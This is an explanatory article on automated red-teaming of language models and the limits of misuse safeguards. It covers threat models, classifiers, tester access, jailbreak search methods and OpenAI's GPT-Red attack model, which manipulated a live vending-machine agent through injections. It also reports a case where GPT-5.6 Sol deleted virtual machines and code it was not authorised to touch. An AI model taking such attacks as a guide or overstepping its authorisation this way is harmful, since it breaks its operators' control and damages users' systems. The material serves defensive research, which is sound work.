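# Automated red-teaming at scale and the limits of AI misuse safeguards

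## What is attacked, what protects it, and who does the testing

Red-teaming means attacking a system in its owner's interest, to find weak points before someone hostile does. For AI models, it means systematically trying to make a model act against its developer's goals or policy, a definition close to the one in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025). A person can do this by hand, typing prompts into a chatbot for days. Automated red-teaming uses software, usually another AI model, to write attacks, read the replies and refine the attacks that came closest to working.

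Developers now run such software on a large scale. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100e GPU-hours for automated attacks on its GPT-5.6 models, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on risks and testing it published with them in July. One A100e GPU-hour is the computing work a single Nvidia A100 processor does in an hour. OpenAI has since released newer models, and the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from the private testing firm Gray Swan, lists a GPT-6.2 Astra from 17 November 2026. The July card is still a good place to start because it covers who attacked the safeguards, what access they had and what sort of criminal OpenAI had in mind.

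Attackers look for a jailbreak, which is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. "Safeguards" here means the technical interventions developers use to keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model, following the working definition in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*.

### Misuse, and two things that resemble it

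That definition of misuse treats the user as the attacker, who asks for harmful help and whom the safeguards have to stop. In a prompt injection, the user is innocent. A third party has hidden an instruction in something the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, to try to redirect the model.

A model can go beyond what its user allowed even when there is no attacker, jailbreak or hidden instruction. In one case, a member of OpenAI's staff authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in its family, to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server). The model could not find machines with those names, so it substituted three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code.

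These problems need separate tests, and a good score on one is poor evidence about another. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 1.000 against known injection attacks that arrive through connectors, the links between a model and outside services, and 0.910 against stronger ones that arrive through search results and function calls. Nobody could tell from those numbers how the model behaves when its own user wants to break into a bank. (OpenAI also writes of "direct" prompt injection, where a user tries to override the instructions of whoever set up the service. The narrower sense, with an outside party and hidden text, is the more useful one for keeping the problems apart.)

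The subject from here on is misuse by people.

### The safeguard stack

The safeguard stack is the set of barriers developers put between a malicious user and the model's abilities. Refusal training teaches the model to decline prohibited requests. Real-time classifiers are separate models that read a conversation as it happens and can block it. In account-level review, the developer examines a user's behaviour across many conversations and can impose sanctions up to a ban. Trusted access loosens the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

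The general strategy is defence-in-depth, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as using multiple layers of independent safeguards so that when one fails, the others still prevent harm. Independence is harder to achieve than having several layers, since a second filter adds little protection if it has the same blind spot as the first.

All this also assumes that the model runs on the developer's servers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and Wang and colleagues point out that a few rounds of further training are generally enough to break its safeguards. Running a downloaded copy also requires no account that the developer could ban.

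Trusted access lowers the other barriers because much of what they block is legitimate work. Suppose a flaw in common server software becomes public, and an administrator asks a model whether her own server runs an affected version. She should get an answer. But a stranger could ask the same question about somebody else's server as a first step towards breaking into it. Help that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual-use.

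The administrator's question is an easy case, because any scanner on the market can provide the answer and a refusal would protect nobody. Other requests are harder to judge. In its post on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Claude's developer Anthropic sorts computer-security requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified counts as benign. Writing an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to gain access, counts as high-risk dual-use, although professional testers do it every week with their clients' permission. Anthropic distinguishes a legitimate tester from an attacker by who is doing the work and under what authority. The text of a conversation often doesn't establish either, so for Fable 5 Anthropic expects to block the whole high-risk group until it has better ways to restrict access to people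 it knows are legitimate.

### Why the universal jailbreak matters most

A narrow jailbreak gets a model to answer one prohibited question but fails on the next. A universal jailbreak works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Developers care far more about universal jailbreaks because of how they expect serious harm to happen.

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. It treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High", the level below "Critical", both in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. For each domain, it has a threat model that describes who might attack, what they want and what currently hinders them.

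In biology, the main worry is that a model helps a novice to acquire or make a known biological or chemical threat and to use it. The second is that it directly helps experts working with known biological threats. In both cases, OpenAI expects the person to probe persistently for dual-use material, because their work will keep going wrong and they will need troubleshooting fitted to the latest failure. Refusals and bans could then together hinder them significantly even if each safeguard occasionally fails, so OpenAI is less concerned about a single response that gets past one of them. This is a hypothesis based on a map of the stages of weaponization that OpenAI developed and validated with outside experts, so it rests on expert judgement about what such a project would involve.

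The computer-security threat model covers three catastrophes: an intrusion into the control systems of physical infrastructure, a flaw in widely used software that lets malicious code spread by itself between machines, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. The groups that might try these, such as mid-tier states and criminal operations, are short of skill, staff time, hardware or money, and a model could supply some of what they lack. OpenAI also wants to stop moderately skilled individuals and small groups who try the same attack on large numbers of poorly defended targets.

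In all these cases the useful help is agentic, meaning the model runs tools, checks the results and tries again over dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model's performance degrades and the attacker's effort rises exponentially. A universal jailbreak removes that extra effort because the attacker finds it once and uses it on every turn.

The word "exponentially" is accurate only if failure has consequences, such as a ban or the loss of the work so far. Suppose, for illustration, that a task takes 50 turns and the attacker's trick at each turn works nine times out of ten. If one failure ends the whole attempt, the chance of getting through is 0.9 to the power of 50, about half of one percent, and the attacker needs roughly 190 fresh starts on average. If the attacker can instead rephrase after a refusal and retry only the turn that failed,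 the expected total is 50 divided by 0.9, or about 56 tries, which is hardly any obstacle. OpenAI's argument therefore depends a good deal on account-level review.

Anthropic mostly agrees that harm requires a long chain of steps. In its draft scale for the severity of computer-security jailbreaks, breadth is one of four things that raise the score, partly because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack that has several. The other three are how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how little effort it takes to use and how easily someone could come across it. But Anthropic's reviewers may also raise the score of a narrow, unreliable technique if a single output is grave enough, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software. One of OpenAI's three catastrophes starts with a flaw of that sort. Somebody still has to turn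 the flaw into a working attack and release it, but this chain is shorter, and the rest of it may not require the model. The argument from many steps therefore looks strong for laboratory work and long network intrusions, but weaker for the discovery of flaws.

The chain also doesn't have to run through a single company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) observes that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that compares different developers' safeguards, thinks the security of the whole field depends heavily on the least protected capable models an attacker can reach.

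Testers define a universal jailbreak differently. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI asked its outside testers for prohibited output on multiple examples, as a first filter before longer trials of whether the model could still carry out real tasks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its draft rating scheme gives the top mark for scope to a jailbreak that works, without specific redesign, across at least two entirely unrelated categories of cyberattack, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A technique could earn that mark and still fail on most of FAR.AI's requests, so the meaning of a report that testers found no universal jailbreak depends on which definition they used.

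### Who tests, and how much they can see

The developer's own team comes first. It has full internal access to the stack and can switch parts of it off. OpenAI's team ran its best jailbreak once with blocking disabled and once with blocking on, which shows how much of the protection comes from the blocking and how much from the model. The team could then change the safeguards and run the same attack again.

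Four private contractors attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, using both skilled people and automated methods. OpenAI prefers firms that have worked on many of its launches because they already know its categories of prohibited content. The drawback is that these firms work for the company whose product they are judging, and the public mostly hears about the results from that company. Gray Swan (2026) distinguishes its private evaluations for AI developers from the evaluations it publishes and pays for itself, over which it says it keeps full editorial control.

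Government institutes are the third kind of tester. The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as an independent technical partner to the laboratories. It tests the most advanced models and tells developers about the weaknesses it finds. Over several rounds of testing GPT-5.6, the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. The institute depends on developers for access but not for income.

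The looser group of testers outside these three includes FAR.AI, the more than 23,000 people in Gray Swan's community of red-teamers, and the freelance researchers who send suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

Testers' access matters at least as much as who they are. An ordinary user sees an answer or a refusal and has to guess which layer was responsible. The user can't keep guessing indefinitely, because the developer may fix the weakness or ban the account. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that realistic tests of hosted models should limit the number of queries. Grey-box access gives testers some inside information that ordinary users do not have. The four firms used a special connection that behaved like the product but also showed them, in real time, how the classifiers had labelled each message. They could also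 read the reasoning of the safety reasoner, the slower monitor model that decides whether flagged content breaks policy. The AI Security Institute had all this and the exact wording of the policy.

Grey-box testers know part of how the safeguards work. If one gets in within an afternoon, an outsider would probably need longer, though it is hard to say how much longer. If a grey-box tester fails, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the same failure by someone who saw only refusals. However, the four firms had a little over a month to test before launch, while an attacker has as long as the model stays on sale.

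## The main views on what testing and safeguards can achieve

An attacker with enough time will probably get past any safeguards a developer can build today. Few people who work on the problem dispute this, and OpenAI concedes it in print. The disagreement is over how useful safeguards are in that case, and how much anyone can learn from a round of testing. Five overlapping positions account for most of the debate, and OpenAI holds two of them outright.

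### Make attacks expensive

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model based on deep learning, and it wants finding one to take an attacker "considerable time and effort." In July, OpenAI had acknowledged the same about GPT-5.6 and wrote that its safeguards should make prohibited activity difficult, uncertain and detectable. "Detectable" refers to the misuse itself, but someone searching for a jailbreak on OpenAI's own service also leaves a trail of refusals.

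The argument for making jailbreaks harder to find is that the extra work can deter attackers if defenders respond quickly. Similarly, manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they hold out against a burglar with tools, and the delay is useful because a guard may arrive in the meantime. OpenAI keeps a response team on call around the clock. If an attacker needs weeks to find a technique and OpenAI blocks it within days of its first use, the attacker gets little in return for the work. Many of the groups in OpenAI's threat model are short of money, staff or skill, so this may be enough to put them off.

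Cost deters a rich attacker much less, since an intelligence agency can afford weeks of expert time. This is harder to ignore with Astra because OpenAI's threat model for it covers well-resourced groups attacking well-defended targets, along with smaller operations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had been less concerned about jailbreaks that work for a single task. For Astra it still gives priority to reusable attacks, but it also tracks narrow failures that would allow an important step towards severe harm. OpenAI also puts no figure on "considerable", so it is hard to say what test result would count as falling short.

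### Treat robustness as provisional

Someone can accept all of this and still distrust any claim that a model is now robust. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the theoretical case. (Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, so this is not just a complaint from outside the industry.)

For about a decade, researchers studying adversarial attacks worked on a toy problem that is still unsolved. The attacker may change each pixel of a picture slightly, for example by at most 8 steps out of 255, and wins if an image classifier then mislabels it. Everyone could agree on what the attacker could do and what counted as a win. Attack software could also use the classifier's gradients, which show how each small change to the input affects the error, to search directly for the worst case.

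Language models have none of those advantages. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so testers usually ask another language model to judge the output. The attacker can type anything. Text is discrete, which makes gradients much less useful, and Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. A defender who can't compute the worst attack can only try attacks that people or programs have already come up with. Rando and colleagues therefore separate the average case from the worst case. They write that newer models may well resist typical attacks better, but worst-case security has barely improved.

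Astra's scores illustrate the difficulty. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI measured a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attacker models had written those prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI points out, the earlier models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training, which is a sensible check on whether Astra had merely learned the attacks it trained on. A fixed set still can't cover techniques invented after it was made.

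The UK AI Security Institute reaches a similar view from practice. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's two years of attacks on leading models, Xander Davies (2025) reported that the team had broken every model it tried. He still thought the progress was real, and credited companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and training. He had seen little sign that cleverer models would see through the tricks without that work, as some people had hoped. But his team's attacks had grown more sophisticated each time the defences improved, and he thought the field was "a long way from cracking it". The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise describes safeguards that are improving and vulnerabilities in every system tested. The UK government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, wrote of "huge strides", a fair description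 of the direction of progress that leaves out how much work remains.

Another position paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), warns of a cycle already seen in work on images, in which researchers publish a defence and a better evaluation later shows that it was flawed.

The claim that worst-case security has barely improved now looks too strong. Davies's team consists of experts looking for any attack that works, so the time it needs to break a model's safeguards is a rough measure of worst-case security. That time rose from minutes to hours between two models released six months apart. The narrower point still holds, since a list of failed attacks doesn't show how much the next one could achieve.

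OpenAI could agree with nearly all of this, but there is a sharper disagreement over secrecy. Rando and colleagues accept that complicated, partly secret defences have clearly protected users, but object that they also prevent rigorous tests that others can repeat. They cite cases from ordinary computer security in which shutting researchers out led to serious breaches. OpenAI's grey-box access addresses this objection for the testers it chooses, while everyone else has to rely on what those testers and OpenAI publish.

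### Decide by who is asking

A conversation often can't show whether a dual-use request comes from a defender or an attacker, so even an excellent classifier needs information from outside the conversation about who the user is, what they have done before, and whether anyone could hold them to account.

OpenAI varies Astra's safeguards by account, so two accounts can get different answers to the same request. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that the company assesses as higher risk get a stricter version, which refuses a wider range of computer-security help. Vetted users get a looser version, which completes 92% of tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 2.4% under the ordinary safeguards.

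In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI notes that a user can spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts and products, with each step permissible by itself. A safeguard that reviews each conversation separately would miss such a project, however accurate it was. But OpenAI calls account-level enforcement, such as bans, "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field because it will also affect people doing valuable defensive work. It gives this as a reason for expanding trusted access.

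The argument also gets stronger as models improve, because who is asking matters far more when a model helps attackers as much as defenders. In July OpenAI considered broad access to dual-use cybersecurity help a net benefit, since its tests suggested that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks on well-protected targets, but it warned that this opportunity might narrow. Less than two months later it judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

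Astra's safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work and tasks with no obvious connection to security. This is one of the serious objections to them, and OpenAI acknowledges it. The company expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. A researcher whose work is affected has to apply for looser restrictions and wait.

Exclusion is harder to fix by tuning. Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions went first to a small group of testers. Individuals can apply to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, but the biology programme takes only organisations, and OpenAI is restricting access from what it considers high-risk jurisdictions. A volunteer in one of those jurisdictions who maintains widely used software may do work as useful as that of a bank's security team, but have no institution to vouch for her. Defenders of verification can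 correctly reply that she loses nothing in absolute terms, because without it everybody would get the strict version. But if the bank gets the less restricted version and she doesn't, attackers may find her software an easier target than the bank's.

Another concern is privacy, because a company that judges users by their history has to keep and examine that history, and proof of identity attaches a name to it. A security tester's record might show which of her clients' systems are weak. Verified accounts are also worth stealing, since whoever takes one over gets the looser safeguards. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for, and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they get expanded cybersecurity access.

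None of this refutes the basic argument for verification, because the alternatives are to help every stranger with an exploit or to help nobody. But verification shifts part of the burden of misuse onto people who have done nothing wrong, especially those without an employer or a passport from a favoured country.

### Set a common floor

The first three views judge each developer's safeguards separately, but FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race between the attacker finding a model that complies and the attacker giving up, settling for something less severe or attracting the attention of security staff. FAR.AI found that the estimated cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. If that is right, making the best-defended model twice as hard to break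 would do little to protect the public while a comparable model costs almost nothing to break.

Developers have usually compared a new model with their own previous one, which can show improvement even when the new model is still easy to break. FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers already defend against in their products, so no company can claim that the standard is impossible to meet. Passing shows only that a model withstands these attacks, and FAR.AI says explicitly that it does not certify the model as secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts, use it to direct scarce testing budgets, or take it as a reference point in international talks.

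FAR.AI also treats robustness as provisional, since it states its results as a price and plans to revise the standard as attacks change. Davies also found large differences between providers and attributed the gains to investment, which supports FAR.AI's claim that weak safeguards are a choice rather than a limit of the technology.

The argument has two limits. A floor for hosted products can do little about models whose weights anyone can download. The argument also assumes that an attacker can swap one model for another. Several models may be equally useful for help with a well-documented poison, but perhaps only one or two in the world can help find an unknown flaw in a hardened browser. In that case, the safeguards on those models determine most of the risk until competitors catch up. Each kind of harm therefore needs its own list of "capable" models.

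### Test the product against realistic attackers

Wang and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI wrote their roadmap as a criticism of research on red-teaming. They argue that conference papers keep adding risk categories, test sets and attack methods, but collectively do not prioritise the right problems. Their argument depends on three terms. A model is the trained network. A product is an application that uses the model. A system is the product in its surroundings, including the monitoring, engineering staff and users.

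Wang and colleagues argue that what counts as harm depends on the product. A tool that helps novelists brainstorm may need to write scenes that a maths tutor for children should never produce, and much of what chatbots refuse to provide is available in public libraries. Tests built on abstract social biases or ethical principles can therefore measure something that no developer set out to prevent. Wang and colleagues want testers to start from the product's own safety specification, or infer a plausible one if none exists, and to know what would breach it and how to measure that. Testers should also attack the whole product, because a model that is safe by itself can become dangerous once someone connects it to a payment service or lets it run code. Yet most of the 200-odd safety evaluations covered by recent surveys tested models without their context of use.

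On this view, researchers should also specify who the attacker is, what they want, how much computing power they have and whether they can keep trying. For chatbots, Wang and colleagues think attacks spread over a conversation deserve priority over single-message attacks. Filters handle single-message attacks more easily, developers can quickly patch many of those that get through, and models trained to resist them remain highly vulnerable to longer exchanges. Other products fail differently. A video generator can start from an innocent nature scene and drift into gore. An agent may appropriately create a sensitive image and have access to email, but still cause harm by sending the image to the wrong person.

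They also distrust scores. A tester who tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops will report a failure rate of 100%. If the tester also tries 99 attacks that fail, the rate drops to 1%, although the model is just as vulnerable. Artificial settings can also distort results, because a model facing wild threats from a researcher may treat the exchange as an exercise and respond accordingly. Wang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how far their test differed from real conditions, including how a paid tester's skill and motivation differ from a criminal's.

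Their main conclusion is that research should concentrate on defending the system. Getting every refusal right is critical only where a single answer could do outsized or catastrophic harm. Most realistic misuse takes many turns, which gives the developer other chances to step in. The developer can judge a whole conversation or an agent's whole run, look for users who keep probing, and patch a weakness before many people exploit it. If a small share of users sends a large share of the harmful requests, banning them prevents much of the harm. To enforce bans, the developer needs reliable proof of identity and ways to spot one person behind many accounts, and the authors want more research on both. The monitors then become targets, so red teams should try to finish a harmful task without setting them off.

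The scheme's weakness is that a developer that writes its own specification can write an easy one. Wang and colleagues partly address this by asking testers to look for harms the specification leaves out. They also concede that testing against policies may miss risks to society at large, and that studying those risks would require people to agree on a definition of harm, which they don't. FAR.AI's floor avoids some of this difficulty for the most serious misuse, because every model faces the same attacks whatever its developer has promised.

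Some developers now test roughly as the roadmap recommends. OpenAI attacked Astra together with its safeguards and concentrated on techniques that carry over between tasks and keep working in long interactions. Rando and colleagues want scientific work to move in nearly the opposite direction, towards small formal problems that allow exact measurement. They consider attacks on messy real products a separate, legitimate kind of research, as long as researchers make clear which kind they are doing.

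### Where the views part

Much of the remaining dispute is about evidence, including whether automated red-teaming finds the attacks that people find. Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025, citing work from 2024, that manual attacks were still better than automated ones at finding the worst inputs. OpenAI has since built GPT-Red, an attack model for internal use, with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. It argues that red-teaming has to scale up along with the models. If GPT-Red still misses attacks that a skilled person would try, testing with it shows little about how well the safeguards would hold up against skilled people, however much computing power is used.

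Even the units differ, with OpenAI reporting hours of computing, FAR.AI estimating dollars, and Davies using his team's working time, which he calls a pretty rough metric. Nobody has shown how to convert one into another. Each figure also depends on what the testers count as success, and they disagree about both that and what makes a jailbreak universal. Results also depend on the choice of judge. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses.

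OpenAI trains refusals in biology separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same input. Separate training may make their failures independent, but only testing each layer alone and all of them together can show whether it does. Account signals need similar testing, because they help when they add information that the text lacks, and a stolen account with a clean record may add none.

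What safeguards can achieve depends mostly on whether repairs last. OpenAI and Wang and colleagues both rely on fast repair after a safeguard fails. The UK institute expected further testing to find more jailbreaks like those it had reported in GPT-5.6, even after OpenAI had worked to fix them. If a repair stops only the reported version of an attack, the next version takes the attacker very little effort, and the case for trying to make attacks harder is much weaker. A repair that stops the whole family of attacks would make each new round harder for the attacker.

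## How automated campaigns work, and whether they find what skilled people find

Researchers have used language models to attack other language models since at least 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. In the simplest form, the attacker is an ordinary model prompted to write awkward questions. Developers now also train models specifically to attack. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, used reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker for each attack that works and so makes similar attacks more likely. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described also using reinforcement learning against a browser agent, a model that clicks and types on web pages for its user. OpenAI's current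 attacker, GPT-Red, is the main evidence that software can beat people at writing attacks. But writing attacks is only one stage of a campaign, and how to interpret the results depends on the other stages.

### The campaign loop

A campaign starts with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker can do and what the target must not do. Many test sets define the second part with a fixed list of forbidden requests. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, object that no list covers every risk, and that a model trained to refuse the listed requests may have memorised them. Their method, developed at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, instead starts from written policies, using the 14 categories of unsafe content that Meta defined for its Llama Guard classifier. When a policy changes, testers can rewrite a definition instead of collecting new examples.

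The attacker model then reads the policy and writes candidate attacks. Hu and colleagues have it write 1,000 to 10,000 in a single pass, with no human suggestions about technique.

Next, the campaign runs the candidates on the target. Large commercial models are expensive to query and limit how often they can be queried, so Hu and colleagues first try the candidates on a small open model. They report that attacks which beat this stand-in usually beat the real target too. That may not hold when the target is much harder to break than the stand-in. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks from a public contest on every model in it. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, had a 0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had worked on Opus succeeded against each of the other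 models between 44% and 81% of the time. The contest was about prompt injection, and jailbreaks may behave differently, but the result suggests that testing on a weak stand-in is a poor way to find attacks that work on a strong model.

A judge, usually another model, then decides which attacks worked, and its mistakes affect every later stage. Because models also vary their replies at random, Hu and colleagues collect five replies to each prompt and count a success only if the judge labels all five unsafe.

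Thousands of successes may be one attack with a few words changed, so the campaign has to remove duplicates. Hu and colleagues break each prompt into pairs of neighbouring word fragments. For any two prompts, they divide the number of distinct pairs found in both by the number found in either. If the result is at least one third, they treat the prompts as the same attack.

Someone also has to reproduce each finding before engineers spend time on it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT families.

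The surviving attacks vary widely in how much they would help a criminal. OpenAI ranked jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 partly by whether the model could still do useful work under them. It tested this on CyberGym, a set of computer-security tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak from the automated campaign and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attacker still completed 10.0%.

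Repair can mean retraining the model, retraining a classifier or rewriting a policy. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's safeguards partly by extending them to cover universal jailbreaks that its automated campaigns had found. After the repairs, the jailbreak that had completed 10.0% of the CyberGym tasks completed none.

That retest used the attack the engineers had just worked to stop. For Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that old weaknesses had not come back. It also ran new rounds with its latest attackers, which are a harder test because they can find weaknesses the engineers have not seen.

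Software can now run most of this loop. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent built by their company, Dreadnode. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them, scores the results, rates their severity and classifies them under standard security frameworks. Older tools, such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak, require the operator to write code or set up each run by hand. Dheekonda and colleagues claim that their agent cuts weeks of work to hours, and report that its attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded about 85% of the time without any human-written code.

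The vendor reported these figures for its own product, from a case study of one model. The claimed time savings are still plausible because operators used to spend those hours assembling tools, though they must still decide what is worth attacking.

### How the software searches

Attack software looks for new attacks in four main ways. One is optimisation, in which the software measures how close a prompt came to succeeding and calculates changes to the wording that should bring it closer. Rando and colleagues stressed that this calculation is unreliable because text comes in separate units. Hu and colleagues add that gradient-based methods often produce weak attacks with little variety.

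Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself. This training is expensive, but the model can use what it has learned on the next target.

Search at test time uses computing power to attack one target without changing the attacker. The attacker can repeatedly refine a promising attempt, or write a huge number of independent attempts and keep the best. Refinement has been more common, but Hu and colleagues got better results with the same amount of computing by writing many candidates at once, possibly because refining one idea means abandoning the others.

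Recombination takes known techniques from a catalogue and tries them together. Dreadnode's catalogue holds more than 45 attack strategies and 450 ways to transform a prompt. Pairing each strategy with each transformation gives over 20,000 combinations, more than any person would work through. But recombination will not find an attack that depends on an idea that isn't in the catalogue.

Large campaigns mix these methods. OpenAI combined optimisation, reinforcement learning and test-time search when it used 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

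### Why a high success rate can be a bad sign

Suppose an attacker knows ten tricks, one that works 60% of the time and nine that each work 50% of the time. If it uses them all equally often, it succeeds in 51% of attempts. If it uses only the best one, it succeeds in 60%. Any use of a weaker trick lowers the overall success rate, so an attacker rewarded only for success will drift towards a single trick, even if that trick is only slightly better than the rest. The developer learns to block that trick and sees the success rate collapse, but doesn't find out about the other nine, which each work half the time.

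Hu and colleagues make the same point about real attackers, and propose three further measures. The first is coverage, the share of policy categories in which the attacker finds enough distinct successes within a fixed budget. For tests in one language,

coverage = (1/P) × Σ 1[x_p > N],

where P is the number of categories and x_p is the number of distinct successes in category p. The term in brackets counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Hu and colleagues set the threshold N at 1,000 successes from 10,000 candidates.

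Diversity is the average number of separate topics per category, counted among up to 1,000 successful prompts in each. A program counts the topics by grouping prompts with similar meanings, which catches repetition that comparing words would miss.

Fidelity measures how closely the attacks resemble what people really type. It relies on perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. Hu and colleagues tune a small model on real user prompts and divide the perplexity of those prompts by the perplexity of the attacks. A score near 1 means the attacks look about as ordinary as real prompts.

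They then trained Google's Gemma-3 27B as an attacker against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and varied which successful attacks it learned from:

| Attacker | Average success rate | Coverage | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.1% | 64.3% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Trained on a random sample of successes | 56.2% | 92.9% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successes with near-duplicates removed | 52.5% | 85.9% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
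| The same, plus training towards realistic wording | 48.4% | 85.9% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Training on a random sample of successes more than doubled the success rate, but the attacks covered fewer topics and read less like real prompts. Diversity fell by only about 7%, so the attacker kept most of its range. Removing near-duplicates from the training data almost doubled the diversity and lowered the success rate by less than four points, though a developer who looked only at the success rate would have rejected the change.

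Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage when the attacks are meant to find risks, diversity when they are meant to produce training data, and fidelity when they are meant to estimate how often real users will get a harmful answer. They chose several of the thresholds by hand and did not test commercial reasoning models, so the size of the trade-offs could be quite different on a product like GPT-5.6.

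They also simulated repair by training the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then retraining the attacker against the repaired target. After two rounds, the trained attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, while its diversity fell only slightly, from 321.0 to 306.3. The untrained attacker's success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. Retesting with the attacker used before the repair could therefore make the repair look better than it is.

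### GPT-Red

Another way to stop an attacker from settling on one trick is to keep improving the target while the attacker learns. OpenAI's July post *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained this way through self-play, against a varied group of defender models that learn at the same time. Once the defenders can block a trick, it stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. This works only if the defenders can still block the first trick after learning to block the second. Otherwise the two sides could keep repeating the same tricks and defenses, though training against a varied group presumably makes that less likely.

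GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. A defender earns a reward for both resisting the attack and completing its user's task. If completing the task weren't required, a defender could score perfectly by refusing to do anything.

Each training environment has its own threat model, which specifies what counts as success and what GPT-Red can write, such as part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* noted in 2024 that no single grader can recognise every successful injection, because an injection can aim at anything the user didn't want. Giving each environment its own goal avoids this problem, since the grader only has to check whether the attacker reached that goal.

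OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs. It calls this amount "unprecedented" for work purely on safety but gives no figure. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tested it against, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red internal because outsiders could misuse a model trained to attack.

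Training seems to have given GPT-Red attack skills that a capable model doesn't show when it is simply told to attack. GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 model instructed to attack each tried to extract secrets from a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used less text.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation, in which it could send attacks and see what tools the simulated agent used. It then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and was still testing new safeguards when it published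 the post.

This is good evidence that attacks found in a simulation can work on a live system whose design the attacker only partly knows. But the evidence comes from one vending machine, and an outsider would have had to build the simulation first.

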